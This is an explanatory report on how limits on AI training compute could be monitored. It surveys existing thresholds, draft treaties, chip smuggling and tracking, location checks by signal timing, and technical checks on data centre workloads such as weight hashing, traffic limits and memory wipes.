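# Monitoring under limits on AI computing power: how much is needed, and whether weaker AI can do it

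## What do limits on AI computing power restrict, and what must be watched?

Limits on AI computing power are rules that set what an AI developer may do, or must tell a government, based on how much computation the work takes. Some are already law and require little more than paperwork. Others are only drafts and would halt the training of more capable AI for years or decades. Their proponents fear superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and want to delay it until someone knows how to control it. A limit does little if nobody can tell when a developer breaks it, so the stricter proposals include plans for monitoring. Critics expect this monitoring to lead to AI-run surveillance of people and organisations. Defenders answer that inspectors need only monitor a few chip factories and data centres. Much of the disagreement depends on how strict the limit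 is and how long it has to last.

### Why rules attach to compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a training run, which creates or changes a model, by its total FLOP, and a chip by its FLOP per second. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply. One training run takes far more compute than one inference. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that inference used most AI compute overall, because so many people use the models. Amazon's cloud division had put inference at 90 percent of its own workload.

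Both jobs run on AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors. Since owners hold a mix of models, analysts usually measure their chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps half of that. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size Amazon had already announced by early 2024, performs 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, 10^25 in twelve days and 10^26 in about four months. Existing laws and draft treaties set their thresholds at these numbers.

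Developers buy so much hardware because AI capability has risen fairly predictably with training compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The link to capability makes compute worth regulating. Most later proposals adopt the same paper's analysis of whether it can be regulated, which rests on four properties of compute.

Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs so much hardware and power. A frontier cluster in 2024 had tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, in a building that could cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse a user or cut one off, and quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Finally, it comes from few suppliers. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing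 Plan A*, lists Nvidia and Huawei among the few companies able to design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers.

The other ingredients of AI are much harder to track and control than computing power. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and a government can't take it back once it is public. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is even harder to count, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it.

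But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The paper acknowledges that a small specialised model may be dangerous, and that regulators would have to move their thresholds as methods improve. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability, makes any fixed threshold less effective over time. It is the main reason a limit that is easy to police now may become hard to police in fifteen years.

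### From a duty to report to a shutdown

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which some rule applies. A mild rule might only require companies to inform the government. The United States was the first to adopt a rule of this kind. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered large computing clusters, whatever they were used for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

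Two other sets of thresholds are in force in late 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 FLOP, and its provider then has a basic set of duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk" and adds heavier duties, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or reasonably foreseeing it, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, but the higher threshold already looked outdated by then. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts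 and EU governments.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its law SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*, these companies must publish a safety framework every year and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

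Neither law stops anyone from training a model of any size, but licensing would block some training until a regulator approved it. In the version Sastry and colleagues discuss, a developer would need a licence to access a large amount of AI compute or to use it for particular purposes. Opponents object that licences keep out new competitors, concentrate power, and encourage big companies to capture the regulator.

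A cap goes further and bans everyone from using more than a set amount of computing power. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a cap that the United States, China and other chip-making countries would agree on and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee. The hardware would report its computation to its custodian and to the agency, and the agency could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms.

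The most extreme limit is a shutdown. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, outlines one called Plan S, which Hamamoto (2026) summarizes in *What Is AI 2040?* as a halt to frontier progress for at least a few years. A harsher version would also require dismantling existing chips and chip factories.

Missing a violation does more harm when the rules are stricter. If a company fails to file a notice required by the EU or California, the public loses some information and the company risks a fine. If a cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, one hidden training run could defeat it. A reporting law can therefore rely mostly on what companies declare, with penalties for lying, but a cap between rival states requires finding activity that nobody declared.

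### Chips, buildings, workloads and people

An inspector can look for evidence in chips, buildings, workloads and people. Chips leave records of who made them, who bought them and where they are. The buildings that house them show up in satellite images and electricity grid data. A workload is whatever a group of chips is computing at a given time, and the most basic question about it is whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. People design the algorithms and buy the hardware, and they sometimes tell others what they know.

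None of these can replace the others. An inspector who finds a data centre still does not know which models run inside it, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that learning more would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns. They also warn that some sites may be underground or inside other industrial plants, where imagery would miss them.

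Monitoring here means any continuing collection of evidence about compliance, from any of the four. Verification is the narrower task of checking that a declared activity is what its operator says it is, and that nothing large goes undeclared. For example, metering power at a registered data centre is monitoring, and comparing the readings with the operator's account of last month's computing is verification. Pervasive surveillance means continuing observation of the general population or of whole professions, rather than of registered facilities.

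How intrusive monitoring is depends on how far it reaches beyond the people who run large facilities and whether it ever stops, more than on whether it watches machines or people. Chips sit in homes too, so a scheme that logged what every gaming computer was doing would be pervasive surveillance even if it never recorded a name. A treaty body that interviewed a few hundred engineers at licensed laboratories once a year would be watching people, but it would not come close to pervasive surveillance. Sastry and colleagues apply this principle in their first guardrail, which excludes small-scale computing and non-AI computing from the rules.

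Some uses of AI are hard to verify for political reasons as much as technical ones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, points to mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where detailed regulation faces severe political obstacles. Limits on large-scale training are easier to verify because such training needs a lot of equipment concentrated in a few places.

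### Two proposals in detail

Two documents set out who would inspect what. The stricter is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could go on using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one, so an owner who used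 only the permitted chips for an unapproved run would not get far with current methods. The coalition would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and would look for violations through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The restrictions and monitoring might have to last for decades.

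The ban would restrict AI development immediately. Its threshold is a tenth of the EU's higher threshold and a hundredth of California's. The authors estimate that two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four to five times the permitted compute.

| Training compute above | Consequence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Proposed by Scher and colleagues |
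| 10^23 FLOP | EU duties for general-purpose models | In force |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's duties for frontier developers | In force |

The other document is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026) and describes it year by year. According to Hamamoto, in 2029 the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, each side sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. Inference continues on machines fitted with devices that check that nobody is training on them. Research restarts openly in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, explained in 80,000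 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models but keep customers' conversations private. Compute keeps growing, reaching 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. In 2035 capabilities pause at the level of top human experts, and careful progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. Semafor's reviewer thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", and its own authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

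The two plans require different kinds of monitoring. Scher and colleagues would keep training runs small and try to hold back research that would make small runs dangerous, so some of the monitoring would have to cover scientists. Plan A allows the amount of hardware to grow and relies on seeing what research data centres do with it. It also aims to finish within about a decade, partly because, as Alexander explains, better chips and algorithms would eventually let cheats work with a few scattered machines.

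That leaves three questions. Who has to be watched under each limit, and how long can monitoring last before inspecting facilities turns into surveillance of the public? Could an AI much weaker than the banned systems do the monitoring, so that enforcement doesn't require building one of them? How much hardware would a society have to give up if it wanted less monitoring?

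## How far does watching chips and data centres go?

The least intrusive way to enforce a compute limit is to track the chips. The United States has some experience with this. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has spent much of that time looking for chips that got there despite the restrictions. Export controls are easier to enforce than a treaty in some ways, but harder in others because Chinese buyers have no duty to cooperate. They still show where tracking fails in practice.

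### From the factory to the data centre

A chip's records begin at the factory, where the count should be most reliable because so few companies make AI chips and each knows how many it shipped. Some companies used to send staff to observe a production run, travel with the chips to the point of delivery and check that no crate had gone missing, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This is expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips.

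After leaving the factory, a chip usually changes hands several times. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that it might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers another chance to divert it. Sellers can check who a buyer is, who owns the company and where the chips will go, but smugglers evade these checks by using shell companies or real firms in unrelated businesses. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

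Customer checks matter for legal sales too, because a US rule of January 2026 makes them a condition for selling some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term but do not appear to change China's push to build its own chips. Those domestic chips are the bigger problem for a future inspector, because chips designed and made in China never appear in American sales records. A worldwide count is therefore impossible without Chinese cooperation.

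A chip registry would put these separate records into one list of every chip's serial number, owner and location. If owners also needed a permit to resell, each chip would have a named owner until someone scrapped it. Inspectors could then compare the number of registered chips with the number the factories had shipped. The United States has had no such system. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

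The remaining check is to visit data centres and count the chips, which can show that some are missing but not where they went. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

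Estimates of how many chips get past all these checks vary widely. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has a median estimate of 466,000, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of these chips were faster than an H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s. That would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

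Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than 300,000 of those H100-equivalents, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI inferred the rest by blending two estimates, one based on known diversions and the other on the number of dealers in China's grey market and the volume each handles. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put it at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

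### Timing a signal

BIS looks for smuggling using trade and licensing data, tips, intelligence, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that it has few resources for this. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but a tracker is useful only until somebody finds it. Location verification repeatedly checks where the chips themselves are, from delivery for as long as they are in use.

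In October 2026, Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways of monitoring chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

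To check a chip's location by signal timing, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and can't be in China. Using several servers narrows the area further.

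A location check based on signal timing is hard to fake, because an owner can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, favours timing because GPS, though much more precise, is easier to falsify. IAPS found that the chips would need only new software, and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

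A slow reply proves very little, however. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply could be in a smuggler's warehouse, broken or switched off. BIS would get leads from this but would still need inspectors to follow them up.

A fast reply can also mislead if someone has copied the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a small device in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware, which are harder to copy. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but the method would need much larger tests before a treaty could depend on it.

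Even a correct location does not reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a processor in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese customers can generally rent chips abroad legally, and Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling totals. This would be a serious gap under a training cap, and closing it would require checking what the chips compute as well as where they are.

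### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Act applies to the high-performance chips in two US export categories, so it would not affect ordinary phones and laptops.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. This could be software, a hardware feature or a physical procedure such as a periodic audit. Companies would have to report any chip whose location they could not confirm, and any sign of tampering. Stronger mechanisms could follow, but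 perhaps not for about four years. Rehman mainly objects that periodic audits need not be random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

The Chip Security Act's fate now depends on the annual defence bill. The defence bill's text, released on December 8, 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Act among three chip measures in the negotiated text. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the measures a few days earlier (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). As of December 9, both chambers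 still had to vote. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would partly close the rental gap.

The chip industry has opposed the mandate, but technical feasibility does not look like the real obstacle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Foster's account deserves some caution because he is a cosponsor of the act, and *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to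 requests for confirmation. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

A weak mechanism seems a bigger risk. The act as drafted would also accept a company's own attestation, according to Newsroom America. The government would then rely on the honesty of the companies it is checking.

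Some opponents have compared the act to government surveillance. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the March text also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. The record would be a government database, though it would cover expensive machines and the organisations that own them.

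### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Location checks only work on chips that are part of the scheme. A state that wanted a secret data centre would use chips that don't respond to the checks, or make its own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors confirm that models and outputs came from the work the operator described, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

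Drawing on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
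| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
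| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Adversarial, and other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a system with several layers would still work if one failed. None of the hardware layers is ready yet, and a determined state could probably get round them until much more research is done. Governments could use the methods that involve people soonest, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and intelligence agencies already exist.

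Whistleblowers can also help find hidden sites, where nobody has installed a meter. A secret data centre needs people to buy the chips, build the site, connect the power and write the code. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 50 people and a 0.5 percent chance for each, that is 22 percent. With 500 people, it is 92 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and people do not decide independently. A government that vets its staff and threatens their families can make all of them less willing to talk. Protection for whistleblowers is therefore very important, but it would be hardest to provide in the countries where it would be most useful.

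Interviews could reveal some of what whistleblowers don't report. Inspectors can ask several employees about the same purchase or the same month's work and compare their answers. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that the technology could be abused.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to the six layers, although defenders of compute limits often mention satellite images. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a short proposal that its author calls very raw, suggests combining the images with electricity and water data and job advertisements to detect hidden construction or training. Combining them should be more informative than using any one source, but much of the suggested data comes from US agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. A government hiding a data centre could falsify its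 own versions of those records. Outsiders would still have the satellite images and whatever their spies could find. IFP, the think tank where Burga works, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation.

### Plan A's model of a covert project

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power could stay hidden. Its Plan A begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029, and the project modelled a Chinese effort to divert chips starting a year before the deal. It assumed that China would be good at hiding chips and that the United States would be good at carrying out the plan. It estimated, with an 80 percent interval, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence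 of a violation.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate after the release in July 2026 was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later. In a branch of the scenario with a covert project, the project has about 500,000.

Half a million H100s at half speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in just over an hour and 10^26 in under five days. A hidden project of that size could therefore break the training ban proposed by Scher and colleagues within hours of starting. Plan A can tolerate such a project for longer, because what matters under that proposal is how far the project lags behind the legal frontier. Plan A calculates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

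They estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal will dissolve or become significantly degraded by then. They therefore see political breakdown as a much greater danger than a successful secret project.

The 10 percent figure assumes that progress depends mainly on compute, and that inspectors could stop the project from using legal AI systems as researchers, even when those systems were as good as top human experts. The authors think covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to speed up AI research dramatically.

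Plan A's openness is a weakness here, since a secret project could read the research that companies publish. The plan therefore holds back algorithmic progress and lets the amount of hardware grow, because ideas, unlike data centres, can leak to covert projects. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic thought this was not enough. Researchers might still find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and Plan A would not stop them from publishing it. By some estimates a human brain does about as much computation as one H100 chip, so a million hidden chips might be ample if anyone learned to use them with the brain's efficiency. One of the plan's defenders replied that sudden leaps made with far less compute than frontier projects use have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success.

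That reply is reasonable for the next few years but weaker over a decade or more, when many more researchers will have much better AI to help them. Another participant noted that secrecy would not solve the problem either. If only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That share is more than twice the top of Plan A's range, though the comparison is rough, since smugglers had longer than a year and faced far less monitoring than Plan A would bring. Those same chips would be about 0.3 percent of the 2029 stock, which is within the range even without any new diversion. Inspectors would have to find them or persuade their owners to declare them. Inspectors would also need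 very accurate records, because a global stocktake that accounted for 99 percent of all chips in 2029 would leave 2 million H100-equivalents unexplained, more than the median secret project.

Monitoring power use would help, up to a point. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 500,000 would need about 700 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place. Split over twenty sites, each would need 35 megawatts, or less with newer chips, which is not unusual for a factory. The team behind the 10 percent estimate reports substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions among its members, so the estimate is better read as a considered guess than as a measurement.

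### Who would be under observation

The monitoring described so far mostly affects businesses. Only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, but many more make servers, distribute or resell chips, or provide cloud computing. The small dealers are the hardest to follow. According to Epoch AI, reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers in China's grey market alone.

The number of sites to inspect depends on the threshold. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents, if 660,000 was 3 percent of it. At most 2,200 sites could have held 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and the true number must be much lower, because the largest data centres hold far more than that. If each site had 100 employees with access to the machines, at most 220,000 people would work under some kind of inspection. With the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues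 propose, the maximum rises to about 1.4 million sites. Most of the actual sites would belong to companies, universities and hospitals, and inspectors could hardly visit them all.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes would also cover AI researchers, who number at most tens of thousands by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Licences for remote access would require identity checks for some cloud customers. None of this requires observing the general public, but intelligence work has no natural limit. An agency searching for a hidden data centre will also examine factories, power stations and military bases that have nothing to do with AI, and will seek information from anyone who might have it.

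## Can inspectors check what a data centre computes without reading everything?

Once inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still need to know what the chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an AI agreement points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. If a treaty bans large training runs but allows the use of existing models, inspectors need to check any company's claim that its chips only do inference.

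No operator would let inspectors read everything its data centre processes, although that would show them what it computes. The data includes customers' conversations and the company's trade secrets, among them its models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the resulting trade-off, in which giving the inspector more assurance may expose something valuable, while protecting the operator leaves the inspector less certain. The inspector has to establish that the operator's account of the work is true and complete, and that the work is allowed, while learning as little else as possible.

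These checks don't have to be perfect. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, which gives a rough target for how much the checks should slow forbidden training on declared machines. If 0.1 percent is hidden, making training 1,000 times slower leaves all the declared machines together about as useful to a cheat as the hidden chips. If 1.4 percent is hidden, a slowdown of about 70 times is enough. Slowing training further would achieve little, because the cheat would rely on the hidden chips anyway.

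### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed scheme. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's built-in software would copy that part at random moments and store a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can recover the data from the code. The timing must be random because an operator who knew it in advance could swap in fake weights.

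The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that matches each hash. They would then re-run parts of the training to check whether they produce the recorded weights. Re-running all of it would take as much computing as the original run. An operator would find it very hard to fake an innocent transcript, since a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of weights.

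Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. The number rises with the world's total computing power and falls with the size of the run, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within a month of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

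By the same arithmetic, the plans now under discussion would need more inspectors. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029, catching the same run would take about 1,500 inspectors. Catching a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take about 15,000.

Shavit acknowledged several gaps. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, although this usually leaves physical damage that an inspector could find. Many chips already sold lack the necessary features. There was also no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or running a climate model, so some chips would have to be exempt.

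Researchers have since improved the re-running step, mostly for customers who pay another company to adapt a model and want proof that the company did the work. Two runs of the same training rarely match exactly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. A check that tolerates small differences can miss some cheating, and *OVIG* (2026) warns that it can miss more when the segment is longer. It instead compares gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights at each step, and uses tests to decide how much honest machines may differ. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) splits a model into blocks of layers and records hashes where the blocks meet, so that a customer can later have any block re-run inside a secure processor. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also combines sealed records with re-runs of selected parts.

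These methods can show that a declared run happened as described, but not that the machines did nothing else. Much of the newer work therefore focuses on the cables that connect the chips.

### Limiting the traffic between racks

Data centres keep AI chips in cabinets called racks, which hold 72 chips each in one current Nvidia design. Large training runs use many racks, which constantly send each other gradients. Inference needs much less communication between racks, because one rack can usually answer a prompt by itself. A data centre typically has a fast network between racks and a slower one for prompts and answers.

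Plan A proposes removing the fast network. By a rough estimate, the slower network has a quarter of the fast one's capacity, which is still enough for training. Inspectors would therefore also install devices that limit how much data enters and leaves each rack.

A limit of 10 megabytes a second should be enough for a rack that answers text prompts. One update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is 10^12 bytes. Sending it at that rate takes 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A training step in an ordinary data centre takes perhaps ten seconds, so a run that sent a full update at every step would be about 10,000 times slower. That is well beyond the target, but a cheat wouldn't train this way and could instead use methods that share smaller updates less often. These might reduce the slowdown to about tenfold, if results from a much smaller model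 hold at this scale.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a stricter version meant to block those methods too. Each group of machines, called a pod, would have only enough memory to run a current frontier model. A router would send each request to a random pod, so pods could not pass unfinished work to a chosen partner. Training takes much more memory than inference, and a single training copy of a model ten times larger than today's best would fill 36 to 71 pods. The company estimates that training such a model under these restrictions would take at least 350 times the usual number of chip-hours.

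That estimate comes from an analysis that Lucid generated with an AI research tool, and nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. Its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's frontier models, so the design would suit a pause at today's level better than the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

Traffic limits protect secrets well, because the inspector sees only how much data passes. They use standard equipment, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could install them securely with a year's notice. In Lucid's version, the main burden on operators would be having to run web searches and other tools outside the pods.

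But that article also identifies a serious gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Making the attempts is inference, so declared racks could do this part while a hidden data centre did the learning. The author concluded that traffic limits alone would hardly slow such training, and proposed three stronger measures, any of which would probably defeat current methods:

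- Account for more than 95 percent of the computing that the declared machines can do.
- Wipe their memory every few minutes.
- Re-run their outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data.

No prototype had reached any of these levels. The author later became more optimistic about the first and third, but warned that all three might fail if AI were already inventing new training methods quickly.

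Inspectors could pursue the first measure by giving the chips puzzles and timing the answers. A chip that is busy with something else answers more slowly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests puzzles that work without inspectors having to trust the chip's software. But inference often uses less than half of a chip's capacity for arithmetic, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. To account for 95 percent of that capacity, an operator would have to fill the rest with useless calculations.

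### Wiping the memory

A rack can't build up a secret model over several weeks if its memory is regularly wiped. To prove a wipe, the machine fills its memory with random-looking numbers that the inspector has specified. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and sets a very short deadline. A machine that had kept other data would be missing some of the numbers and could not recompute them in time. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved model. The inspector learns nothing secret, because it sees only the numbers it specified.

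Wipes work well with traffic limits. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack needs 28 hours to receive a full update of a trillion-parameter model, so a wipe every few hours would erase the update before it finished arriving.

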